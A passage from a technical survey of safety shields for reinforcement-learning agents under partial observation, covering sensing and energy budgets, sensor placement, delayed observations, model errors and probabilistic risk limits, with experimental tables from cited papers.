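An agent that gets stuck at a deleted station will now run out of energy, so any policy that risks this counts as unsafe. The method assumes that the agent can't put off using energy forever, so an agent that hasn't reached the goal must keep returning to the remaining stations. From each remaining station, some safe policy has at least a fixed chance of reaching the goal within a bounded number of steps. If the agent keeps taking that chance, it reaches the goal with probability 1. The budget-and-deadline table doesn't need the marks, because its guarantee is sure and requires every candidate to finish.

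Like the almost-sure shields of Carr and colleagues, this shield keeps the goal reachable but does not force the agent to reach it. The agent must also be able to read its battery level and recognise a charging station. If the battery gauge is inexact, the agent can assume the lowest level consistent with the reading.

Ajdarów and colleagues combined the shield with POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures before each decision. They ran the planner with and without the shield, 1,000 times on each Tiger task and 100 times on each of the others:

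| Task | States | Never ran out (shield / no shield) | Reached the goal (shield / no shield) | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 | 64 | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% | 11 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 | 400 | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% | 494 s |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 22,434 | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% | 65 s |
| Tiger, good hearing | 8 | 100% / 99.9% | 99.5% / 99.4% | Under 1 s |
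| Tiger, poor hearing | 8 | 100% / 86.8% | 57.3% / 48.5% | Under 1 s |

The underwater vehicle has only a rough estimate of its position, and currents can push it sideways unless it uses a stronger move that takes twice the energy. The difference between planning with and without a shield is very large on the 20 × 20 grid, but the planner without a shield was a weak baseline. It ignores the battery level when planning, and it treats an empty battery only as a breakdown from which it can't reach the goal.

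The Manhattan result is less clear. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the shielded car's lower success rate to a quick route with a small risk of running out, which only the unshielded car could take. That is plausible, but chance alone would often produce a gap larger than six runs in a hundred. The shield was much faster to compute for Manhattan than for the 20 × 20 grid, even though Manhattan has far more states. The car always knows where it is, and only the state of the traffic is hidden.

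The Tiger task is the only one in which sensing drains a battery. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other, and the agent can listen before it opens one. Listening uses one of the battery's ten units. Each recharge gives the tiger a 20% chance of swapping places with the treasure, so recharging makes the agent less sure of what it has learned.

With good hearing, each report is right with probability 0.85. Two reports that agree make the agent about 97% sure, and a recharge then lowers its confidence to 78%. With poor hearing, each report is right with probability 0.6, and the agent needs nine agreeing reports to be about 97% sure, which uses almost a full battery. In over 40% of the shielded runs with poor hearing, the agent had not opened a door by the end.

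The task counts as finished when the agent opens either door. The shield therefore guarantees that the agent won't run out of energy, but not that it will find the treasure. No shield could guarantee that with these sensors, however many reports the agent gets, because a report that may be wrong never rules out a door.

Recharging would also help with protection after the goal is reached, because a robot that can always return to a charging station in time could keep taking readings forever.

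### Choosing the sensors before the mission

Sometimes the limit is on how many sensors a designer can install, and using them is free. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, call this the optimal observability problem. The designer has a model with known probabilities and may give the agent at most *B* different observations, not counting the one that marks the goal. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of observations to states keeps the expected cost of reaching the goal below a given threshold.

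Their opening example is a 3 × 3 grid. The agent starts in a random cell and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it always knows its position, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors are enough to match this if they are in the upper two cells of the right-hand column, because the agent can go down when it detects a sensor and right when it doesn't. The mirror image, with sensors in the two left-hand cells of the bottom row, also works. The other 26 ways of placing two sensors are worse. For example, putting them in the middle and right-hand cells of the top row raises the average to 2.75.

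In the same grid, the sensors an agent needs depend on whether the designer limits the worst-case or the average number of steps. An agent with no sensors can reach the corner from any cell in at most four steps by going right twice and then down twice, because a move into a wall leaves it where it is. An agent that sees everything also needs four steps from the far corner. A shield with a deadline of four steps would therefore need no sensors, although the blind plan takes 3 steps on average, compared with 2.25 for an agent that sees everything.

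The choice of observations matters as much as their number. In another example, the agent starts one or two cells from a goal in the middle of a line, and each move fails half the time. Suppose it has two possible observations and no memory. If it can observe which side of the goal it is on, it needs 3 steps on average, as few as with full information. (Konsta and colleagues give 4, which is the average for an agent that starts two cells away.) If it can observe only its distance from the goal, it has to guess the direction, and choosing at random takes 10 steps on average. An agent with memory can learn from how its distance changes, which reduces the average to about 4.74.

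Konsta and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the agent chooses its action from the latest observation alone. If each observation must lead to the same action every time, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. If the agent may choose at random, the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

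*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) made these decidable cases practical for much larger models. The method first finds the best moves in each state for an agent that sees everything. It then groups states that have the same best moves and tries different ways of merging the groups until only *B* remain. It starts with mergers in which all the states share a best move, because one observation is enough for those. An agent with four moves never needs more than four observations to act optimally, however large the grid is.

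On a 20 × 20 grid, this cut the time for one problem from 19 seconds to 0.006 seconds. For agents that may choose at random, the largest solvable problems grew from 400 states to more than 100,000. These figures are for budgets that allow optimal behaviour. With a smaller budget, the method can solve only much smaller problems, such as a 7 × 7 grid. It may then miss a solution because it never splits a group, but any solution it finds is correct.

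For a worst-case shield with a deadline, the design problem is decidable. The undecidability comes from the expected cost over runs of unlimited length, and a deadline rules out such runs. A finite model has only finitely many assignments of observations, so the designer can compute the table for each and check whether *V*ₖ of the initial belief is within the budget. However, *n* states and *B* observations allow up to *B*ⁿ assignments, which may be far too many to try.

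### Averages over endless runs

A controller that runs forever and must keep using its sensors can't stay within a finite total sensing budget. One alternative is to limit its average sensor use per step. Almagor, Kuperberg and Kupferman (2018), in *Sensing as a Complexity Measure*, define the sensing cost of an automaton as the average number of signals it reads per step on random inputs, as the input length goes to infinity. The automaton reads a signal in a given state if the signal's value can affect its next state. They prefer an average to a strict budget because sensor use can balance out over time, so a limit on every run may be too restrictive.

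One of their examples is a cleaning robot that has to check that its dust collector is empty infinitely often. The obvious monitor reads the sensor at every step. A lazier one ignores it for *m* steps, then reads it until the collector is empty, and starts again. If the collector is empty half the time, each round has *m* steps without a reading and on average two with one. The cost is 2/(*m* + 2) readings per step, which is 2/3 for *m* = 1 and about 0.02 for *m* = 100. (The formula printed in the paper is 2/(*m* + 1), but the 2/3 that it gives for *m* = 1 fits the corrected version.)

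A designer can bring the sensing cost arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite monitor reaches zero. Each reduction needs a larger monitor, because the monitor has to count to a larger *m*, and it may also take longer to detect that the collector has been emptied. Almagor and colleagues prove that the lower limit on sensing cost can still be computed in polynomial time from a deterministic automaton, for every requirement that such automata can express.

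This measure is no use for a mission that ends. However much sensing the agent does before it reaches the target, the average falls to zero as the number of steps grows, so a controller that takes one reading and another that takes a thousand both have a long-run average of 0. The same is true of safety requirements with random inputs, because eventually either a violation occurs or it becomes certain that none can, and further readings are then pointless.

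In *The Sensing Cost of Monitoring and Synthesis*, Almagor and colleagues therefore count only inputs that respect the requirement when the task is monitoring. They also prove that among controllers that choose their outputs to meet a safety requirement, there is always one with the lowest possible average sensing, but it can be exponentially larger than the automaton for the requirement.

The proof uses cycles whose lengths are prime numbers, for example four cycles of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7. At each reset the input selects one cycle, and the controller must then keep confirming its position in that cycle. An automaton for the requirement needs 18 states, one for each position and one for the reset. A controller that reads the selection has only one cycle to follow, but one that skips this reading must track its position in all four at once, which gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 combinations. Finding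 the best controller is EXPTIME-complete. The shield's belief is the same kind of memory, and it also grows when the agent senses less.

For goals that a controller must keep reaching forever, even a very large finite memory may not be enough. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) looks for the lowest average cost among controllers that surely meet such a requirement. In one example, waiting costs 1 per step but doesn't count towards the goal. A gamble briefly costs 10 and reaches the goal half the time. A safe option always satisfies the requirement but costs 10 per step from then on.

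A controller with finite memory can lose only a bounded number of gambles in a row before it must take the safe option, because an endless losing streak would otherwise violate the requirement. A losing streak that reaches this bound eventually occurs with probability 1, so the average cost is 10. A controller with unlimited memory can make more attempts in each successive round. If it allows 11 in the first round, 12 in the second and so on, the chance that it ever needs the safe option is less than 1 in 1,000. It can keep its average cost at about 1.01 by waiting longer and longer between rounds.

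A shield can't enforce a limit on long-run average sensing by counting how often the agent has used its sensors. However much the agent has used them so far, it can still bring the average down by using them less later, provided it's in a situation where this is safe. It can keep delaying this reduction indefinitely, just as an agent can put off a goal that has no deadline. A designer can avoid this by limiting the sensing in each block of, say, 100 steps. The shield can then count the uses left in the current block and reset the count when the next block starts.

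### Why an average is harder to compute than a worst case

For a mission that does end, the natural average is the expected total cost. Bertrand and Genest proved that minimising it is undecidable, unlike minimising the worst-case cost. They also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost, even to within a large factor.

The difference arises because the worst-case calculation only has to track the set of possible states, and a finite model has finitely many such sets. The expected-cost calculation also has to track how likely each state is, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values. In the Tiger task without recharging, the tiger could still be behind either door however often the agent listens, so the set of possible states never changes. But the agent's confidence changes with each report, and the best time to stop listening depends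 on that confidence.

A deadline makes the expected cost computable, because it leaves only finitely many sequences of actions and reports. Their number grows exponentially with the deadline, so in practice one has to approximate the expected cost. The designer can compute the worst-case table exactly and have a learning agent look for a low average cost among the pairs that the shield allows. The agent may not find the lowest average, but errors in its estimates can't break the guarantee.

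### Learners that pay for observations

Reinforcement learning also has methods for agents that incur a penalty for observing. Krale, Simão and Jansen proposed an early one, act-then-measure, in 2023. Their agent first chooses its move as if it were about to learn the true state, then takes a measurement only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. This order suits a shield well because, once the agent has chosen a move, the shield can list the observation modes allowed with it, and the agent can pick the one it values most.

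Such an agent minimises average cost, so it may skip a measurement that guards against a rare accident. Suppose a robot's route goes through a doorway that is blocked on 1% of trips. A reading costs 1 and shows whether the doorway is clear. If it is blocked, the robot can take another route at no extra cost. Driving into the obstacle costs 50, so skipping the reading costs 0.5 on average, which is less than the cost of the reading.

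| Strategy | Average cost per trip | Highest cost of any trip | Collisions in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 50 | About 10 |
| Always look | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner will stop looking, because this halves its average cost. A shield that forbids collisions will make it look every time, since one of the possible states in its belief has an obstacle in the doorway. Over 1,000 trips, the shield adds about 500 to the total cost and prevents about ten collisions.

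Raising the penalty makes the robot look only if the penalty is high enough for the actual risk. If the risk of meeting an obstacle is 1%, any penalty above 100 makes looking worthwhile. If only one trip in 10,000 meets an obstacle, the penalty must exceed 10,000. The shield makes the robot look however small the risk is, even if most people would accept it.

The shield can also block a measurement that the learner would otherwise take. Suppose the route has two doorways of this kind and the sensing budget is 2. At the start, the robot could use one unit to check which of two corridors is less crowded, saving three steps on average. If each step and each unit of sensing carry a penalty of 1, the learner would take this reading. The shield forbids it because the robot may need both units for the doorways. With a budget of 3, the shield leaves the choice to the learner.

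A designer who sees the shield forcing or blocking many readings can therefore compare the cost of a larger sensing budget with what the learner would gain from it. A reading may also reveal an error in the model, a benefit that neither the average nor the worst-case cost includes.

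## What a non-deterministic environment model can and cannot guarantee

A shield that forbids collisions in a doorway needs a model of only whether an obstacle is possible, not how often one is there. Such a model is easier to build than a probabilistic one. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) point out in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* that probabilities may be unavailable, change over time or be hard to estimate. An opponent's choices may have no meaningful probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer give their slippery tiles a fixed 0.1 chance of a slip, but in a grid with a pursuer they assume that the pursuer makes the worst possible move.

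### Why extra outcomes do no harm

A sure guarantee carries over from the model to the real system if the model leaves nothing out. More precisely, it must meet three conditions:

- It contains the real starting state and, for every state and action, every outcome that can really occur.
- For every state and observation mode, it gives the report that the sensors really produce. (If a sensor can give different reports in the same situation, the designer can make the reading part of the state.)
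- Its labels, such as "danger" and "target", are correct, and its sensing costs are at least as high as the real ones.

At the start of any real run under the shield, the belief contains the true state. If the belief contains the true state before a step, it also does afterwards, because the update keeps every listed outcome that agrees with the report, and the true next state is one of these. The real run is therefore also a run of the model, with the same actions and reports. The shield guarantees that every such run reaches the goal by the deadline and within the budget, so the real run does too.

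The proof still holds if the model contains outcomes that never occur. These outcomes can only make the shield stricter, because it must account for them too. If the grid robot's model included a fourth layout that the enemy never uses, the robot might need an extra reading to rule it out. A shield built from such a model is maximally permissive for the model but may forbid actions that are harmless in reality.

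### When an invented exit does harm

An almost-sure guarantee, however, can fail if the model includes outcomes that never occur. Suppose a robot can try a short cut through a storeroom whose entrance locks behind it and whose exit is permanently locked. The designer does not know the exit is locked, so in the model, pushing the exit door may either open it or leave it shut. In the model, a robot that keeps pushing gets out with probability 1, so an almost-sure shield lets the real robot enter the storeroom, where it is trapped.

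A shield with a deadline would keep the robot out of the storeroom, because in the model the door may stay shut every time, which makes the worst-case cost-to-go from there infinite. A shield that only prevents harm would correctly let the robot in, because being stuck violates no safety requirement.

Carr and colleagues prove both halves of this contrast for their shields. Their theorem for avoiding bad states and reaching a goal with probability 1 assumes a model with exactly the real transitions. For avoiding bad states alone, the model may also contain extra transitions. The sentence introducing this second theorem reverses the condition by requiring every transition in the model to be real, which would let a designer omit transitions into bad states. The formal definition is correct. Their experiments did not test either case, because the shields used accurate models.

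| Guarantee | Real transitions missing from the model | Extra transitions in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | Can break it | Harmless |
| Reach the goal on every run by a deadline | Can break it | Harmless |
| Reach the goal with probability 1 | Can break it | Can break it |

### What ignoring probabilities costs

The sure guarantee's tolerance is a drawback when an action can fail repeatedly. On the icy cell described earlier, each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.9, but the model includes runs in which every attempt fails, so the deadline shield cannot start.

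Designers usually fix this by assuming a limit on how many times in a row an action can fail. If the limit is two, the model needs a counter in its state, and after two failures it lists success as the only possible outcome. Three attempts are then always enough, so the shield can start.

The assumption is false whenever three attempts in a row fail, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001 for each icy cell. If the route has twenty such cells, the probability that it fails somewhere is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A looser limit makes this less likely but requires a longer deadline:

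| Failures allowed in a row | Steps needed for twenty icy cells | Chance that the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 88% |
| 1 | 40 | 18% |
| 2 | 60 | 2% |
| 3 | 80 | 0.2% |

The robot needs only about 22 steps on average, so planning for 60 is very cautious. Assuming a limit on the total number of failures along the route works much better here. With a limit of six, 26 steps are enough, and the assumption is wrong with a probability of only 1.2%. A limit on each cell has to allow for the maximum number of failures on all twenty cells at once, which almost never happens.

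These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If a cold night makes the whole route more slippery, failures cluster, and either assumption is wrong more often.

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, also count the total number of failures. They start from an ordinary game between a controller and its environment and add "disturbance edges" for things that may go wrong at any time. Their method computes how many disturbances the controller can withstand from each state, and finds a strategy that withstands as many as possible. This avoids treating disturbances as the opponent's moves, which would often make the game unwinnable, and modelling them realistically, which would take much work and make the game far larger.

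They illustrate this with a girl whose father repeatedly asks her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry, and she fails only if this happens infinitely often. If she sends her younger brother, he may drop the jug, and a single accident makes her fail. All three strategies win if nothing goes wrong, so an ordinary game does not distinguish between them.

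The robot on the icy route can survive six failures if it has a deadline of 26 steps, and any finite number if it has no deadline. The number of times the method calls an ordinary game solver grows only linearly with the size of the game, but the method assumes that the controller sees the current state.

### Fairness restores arrival but gives no deadline

Instead of choosing a limit, a designer can assume that the environment is fair, meaning roughly that bad luck always ends. Aminof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this assumption:

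- **Stochastic fairness:** every listed outcome has some positive probability, which may be unknown, and the strategy must reach the goal with probability 1.
- **State-action fairness:** if the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, each of its listed outcomes also occurs infinitely often. The strategy must reach the goal on every run of this kind.

Under both versions, a robot that keeps trying gets off the ice. Aminof and colleagues show that the same finite-memory strategies work under both versions when the goal is only to reach certain states. The two versions can differ for other temporal goals, including co-safe ones.

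Their example has three positions in a row, left, middle and right. The system starts on the left. From either end it always moves to the middle, and from the middle it may go either way. One possible run is left, middle, right, middle, repeated forever. This run is state-action fair, since the system leaves the middle in both directions infinitely often. But it never achieves the goal of being on the left and being there again two steps later, because whenever the system reaches the middle from the left, it continues to the right. If the direction were random, the system would achieve the goal with probability 1.

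This matters for the product of a model and an automaton, which turns a co-safe formula into a goal of reaching certain states. Aminof and colleagues found that some published planning algorithms that use this kind of construction are correct only for stochastic fairness, although they were presented as handling state-action fairness.

Neither version gives a deadline. However many steps the robot has, a fair run may begin with that many failures, so *V*ⱼ stays infinite and the deadline shield still cannot start. The robot also cannot refute a fairness assumption during a run, because the failures could always stop later. It can refute an assumption of at most two failures in a row if it can observe the third failure.

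Fairness of the environment is also separate from the fairness that Carr and colleagues require of the agent. Even if the ice is fair, so that repeated attempts to leave it would eventually succeed, a robot that never tries will stay on it.

### When the model leaves something out

If the model omits a real outcome, the proof above fails at the belief update, because the true state may no longer be in the belief. The shield can detect this only when a report is inconsistent with every candidate state, which leaves the belief empty. Until then, it keeps applying its rule to a set of states that does not include the true state.

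Suppose a robot stands at a fork between two paths, each ten cells long. The target is in the last cell of the left path, and a pit is in the last cell of the right one. According to the model, the action "left" always leads to the left path. In reality, a wheel sometimes slips and the robot ends up on the right path. A cheap sensor reports only that the robot is on a path, while a better one reports which path it is. If the wheel slips, the result depends on which sensor is on:

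| Sensor | Cost per reading | Report | Belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | Left path | The robot drives into the pit |
| Cheap | 1 | "On a path" | Left path | The robot drives into the pit |
| Better | 2 | "On the right path" | Empty | The shield detects the error |

The controller with the lowest sensing cost never turns on the better sensor. In the model, the robot is certain to be on the left path, so a reading would add no information, and the worst-case cost from the fork is 0. Minimising sensing cost therefore removes the readings that would test the model.

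Late detection also delays the robot. A robot that discovers the error in the *n*th cell has to drive *n* cells back to the fork, so the mistake adds 2*n* steps. With a deadline of 15 steps, it can still reach the target in time only if it discovers the error by the second cell.

If the designer adds the slip to the model and assumes it happens at most once, the shield requires a reading from the better sensor. The cost of the guarantee rises from 0 to 2, and the shortest possible deadline rises from 10 steps to 12.

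A designer who does not know what the model is missing can still require a good reading every few steps and include its cost in the budget. This limits how long a detectable error can go unnoticed, but it does not help when an error leaves the robot in a state that looks just as expected. Neider and colleagues do not have this problem because their controller can compare the intended state with the observed one.

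The program must also handle an empty belief as a special case. The shield allows a pair if every possible next belief is within budget. An empty belief has no next beliefs, so a literal implementation would allow every pair. It would also treat the mission as complete, because a belief counts as accepting if all its candidates are accepting, and an empty belief has no candidates.

A better response is to stop, if stopping is safe, or to build a new belief from all states that are consistent with the latest report. If this belief's value in the table is within the remaining budget, the shield can continue. The guarantee then holds again, provided the robot has not already violated the requirement unnoticed and the model is missing nothing else. The designer has to compute the table for such beliefs in advance, since they may never occur in the original model.

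### Observations that arrive late

Real sensors also report with a delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a form of hidden state. If reports arrive δ steps late, the shield has an old state and the actions the agent has chosen since then, but not the environment's responses. It treats those unseen responses as non-deterministic, computes the set of all states that could have resulted (a belief), and allows an action only if it is safe in every one of them.

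Their algorithm first computes the shield for a delay of zero, then increases the delay one step at a time. If no strategy can keep the agent safe when it starts in a given state with a short delay, none can with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard that state before the next round. This makes the computation practical, although its worst-case complexity is still exponential in the delay.

When an override replaces an unsafe action, it can choose the replacement that leads furthest from danger, on average over the possible states, or it can aim for states that remain safe under the longest delay. Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, that these two measures can differ by any amount. A state can be arbitrarily many steps from danger and still be impossible to keep safe with a short delay. This happens when the agent will later reach one of two states,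 each requiring the action that is fatal in the other, and the delay prevents it from learning which one it is in. In the experiments, however, both measures usually led to the same action.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a driving program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approach an uncontrolled crossing, and the shield must prevent a collision however the other car brakes or accelerates. In another, pedestrians near a crosswalk may move one metre in any direction every half second, which is also the length of each step of delay.

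They used a separate grid world to measure the effect on performance. A robot collected treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The scores are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps, and the figures for the mask come from the thesis:

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compute the shield, two cars | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
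| Time to compute the shield, pedestrians | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |
| Treasures collected with a mask | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures collected with an override | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the override | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps reduced the score by about 40%. In the driving simulator, the shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested, but longer delays made the car brake earlier and for longer. The shield also switched on and off repeatedly because it guarded against dangerous behaviour by the other car that did not occur.

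Although the safety requirement held, the car sometimes reached states in which the shield allowed no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretisation errors, which arise because the model rounds positions to the nearest two metres and speeds to the nearest metre per second. The model must have omitted some real outcomes, because if it had included them all, the shield would always have allowed at least one action.

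As a precaution, the model overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking, but this does not guarantee that it includes every possible outcome. The model treats two cars as colliding if they are equally far from the crossing. A car that is slightly ahead and brakes harder than the model predicts could therefore enter an unsafe state that the shield did not account for.

In his thesis, Cano Córdoba considers the method not yet ready for real vehicles. A conservative model worked well enough in the simulator, but each application needs its own adjustments. Preparing for the worst case can make a car so cautious that users lose trust in it, and delays make this worse. He therefore questions whether shields without probabilities are viable for such uses at all. His shield's behaviour is also undefined if the real world departs from the model.

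### Narrowing the model at run time

A shield can allow more actions if it learns about its environment while running. The grid robot already does this in a simple way when a reading rules out one of the three layouts. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to unknown physical quantities, such as how well a train's brakes work.

In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration *u*, the actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield has only a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. It uses the two upper bounds to compute how far and how fast a command to accelerate could carry the train before the next decision. The braking rate it can rely on is the lower bound on θ times the maximum braking command, minus the upper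 bound on φ.

For instance, suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second and the maximum braking command is 1 metre per second squared. If the known bounds are θ ≥ 0.5 and φ ≤ 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 metres per second squared, and the shield must reserve 500 metres for stopping. If measurements tighten the bounds to θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85, and the shield needs to reserve only about 235 metres.

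An expert proves in advance, with a proof assistant, that the shield's rule is safe for all bounds that contain the true values. The expert must also prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. At run time, the shield only inserts the current bounds into a formula, which added at most 15% to training time. Across the case studies, 27 of the 32 proofs were automatic or needed only trivial help, and an experienced user could complete each of the others in under an hour.

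Measurements contain noise, so a new bound could be wrong. The designer therefore sets a safety budget ε, the total probability of error the system may accept. Each new bound uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps using its existing bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that a run then stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

The agent can choose which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could discard every measurement except the most favourable one. For the same reason, it cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. On a track with an unknown slope, a measurement also becomes less informative about the slope as the train moves away from where it was taken, so the shield loosens its bound with distance until it gets a new measurement.

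All this depends on what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment. Every real transition must be possible in the model when the unknown quantities have their true values, as in the proof for non-deterministic models. The measurements must also follow the stated noise distribution, and any assumptions about the unknown quantities, such as a limit on how quickly the slope can change, must hold. The shield reads the rest of the state directly, so the method does not track beliefs.

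They compared agents with no shield, with the adaptive shield and with a shield that never updates its bounds. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, uneven slopes | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
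| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. This shows little about the statistical part of the guarantee, because the simulated environments met the assumptions and the safety budgets were only 0.001 for all of training on the hilly route and one in ten million per episode elsewhere. The returns are more informative. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the return the fixed shield lost on the hilly route, and most or all of it on the other tasks.

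In the river task, the robot must find a bridge in the dark and can see the bridge only from close by with its lamp on. With the fixed shield, the robot never learns to cross, because it can never establish where the bridge is. With the adaptive shield, it learns to approach the river, turn on the lamp and follow the bank until it finds the bridge. In the aircraft task, the shield treats the other aircraft as an opponent until observations show that the aircraft is following the standard avoidance rules. The shield can then allow gentler manoeuvres.

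Feng and colleagues assume a known noise distribution. Other methods estimate outcome probabilities from experience. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its model during training, and the first update usually changes the shield considerably.

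## Shields when probabilities are estimated from data

Some tasks have no risk-free strategy. If every route crosses ice from which the robot may slide into a pit, a shield that forbids all danger cannot let the robot start. A shield can instead limit the probability of danger, for example by ensuring that the robot enters danger on at most 5% of runs. Guaranteeing this limit requires the probability of each outcome, which designers usually have to estimate from data.

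When probabilities are estimated from data, a shield's guarantee combines the probability that a run succeeds if the model is right and the confidence that the model is right, which depends on the data. Running the robot more often does not average out errors in the model. Over a thousand runs with a correct model, accidents occur at about the expected rate, but a wrong model affects all thousand runs.

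### Why limiting each risk does not limit the total

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study the simplest case, in which the shield sees the state and knows every probability. A common design blocks an action if it raises the agent's lowest achievable risk by too much, but this does not bound the total risk.

Their example amounts to a robot that crosses three stretches of track. On each of the first two, it can take a safe route or a short cut with a 10% risk of crashing. The third stretch always has a 10% risk. One short cut gives a total risk of 19% and two give 27.1%, so a limit of 20% permits only one. At both choices, the short cut raises the least achievable risk from that point on from 10% to 19%, so a shield that compares only these figures must treat the two short cuts alike. If it allows both, the robot can exceed the limit,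 and if it blocks both, it forbids a short cut that would have been acceptable. The shield has to remember whether the robot has already taken a short cut.

A fixed limit on the risk after each action bounds the total risk, but only loosely. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study shields that allow an action only if some later strategy keeps the risk below a limit λ. They prove that if such a shield always has an action to allow, the risk over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With a limit of 10% and 20 steps, the bound is about 88%.

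Even a shield with memory cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. A robot that would take the fatal exit in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to die. When the robot tries to take the fatal exit in room 1, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room 2. Allowing the fatal exit in both rooms can break the limit, and blocking it in either room interferes with a robot that is within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some model causes this conflict. The budget-and-deadline shield avoids the problem because its guarantee applies to each run separately, whereas a probability depends on all the runs the robot might have had.

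They propose several compromises:

- An **optimistic** shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all other branches. It never blocks an acceptable agent, but in the example it allows both fatal exits.
- A **pessimistic** shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It keeps within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a shield that forbids all avoidable risk.
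- A **saturated** shield keeps within the limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example, it could allow the fatal exit in room 1 with probability up to *p* and in room 2 with probability up to 1 − *p*, for any fixed *p*.

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield by starting with one that forbids all avoidable risk and going through a log of the agent's past choices. They allow each choice if the worst policy that the shield would then permit is still within the limit. The shield can also be expanded to allow more choices during use, but only between episodes. If it were expanded within an episode, it could allow the fatal exit in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would always die.

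The table shows results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Each entry gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

| Task | No shield | No avoidable risk | Limit on each action | Grown during use | Grown from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
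| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone, small grid | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone, large grid | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The shield that limits each action did nothing in two of the four tasks and broke the limit in both. On the large drone grid, however, it was safer and more permissive than the new shields, whose advantage is therefore their guarantee. The new shields also need more data, about 40,000 construction steps in most cases, but even the slowest handled over 700 queries a second.

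### Letting the agent divide the risk

Another way around the conflict is to have the agent reveal its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a violation budget to the current state, which is the most risk the agent may still take. With each action, the agent also chooses the budget it will have in every state that could come next. The shield checks two conditions:

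1. The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is no more than the current budget.
2. No state receives a budget below the least risk achievable from there.

The first condition keeps the total risk within the original limit, and the second ensures that the agent always has an allowed choice. In the two-room example, a robot that plans to take the fatal exit in room 1 must assign that room a budget of 100% and room 2 a budget of 0% before the coin toss. The shield then blocks the fatal exit in room 2. A robot with the opposite plan assigns the opposite budgets, so the shield can allow either plan.

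This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that have access only to the choices made along the current run. But it makes the agent's task harder, because the agent must learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

### Robust shields from sampled transitions

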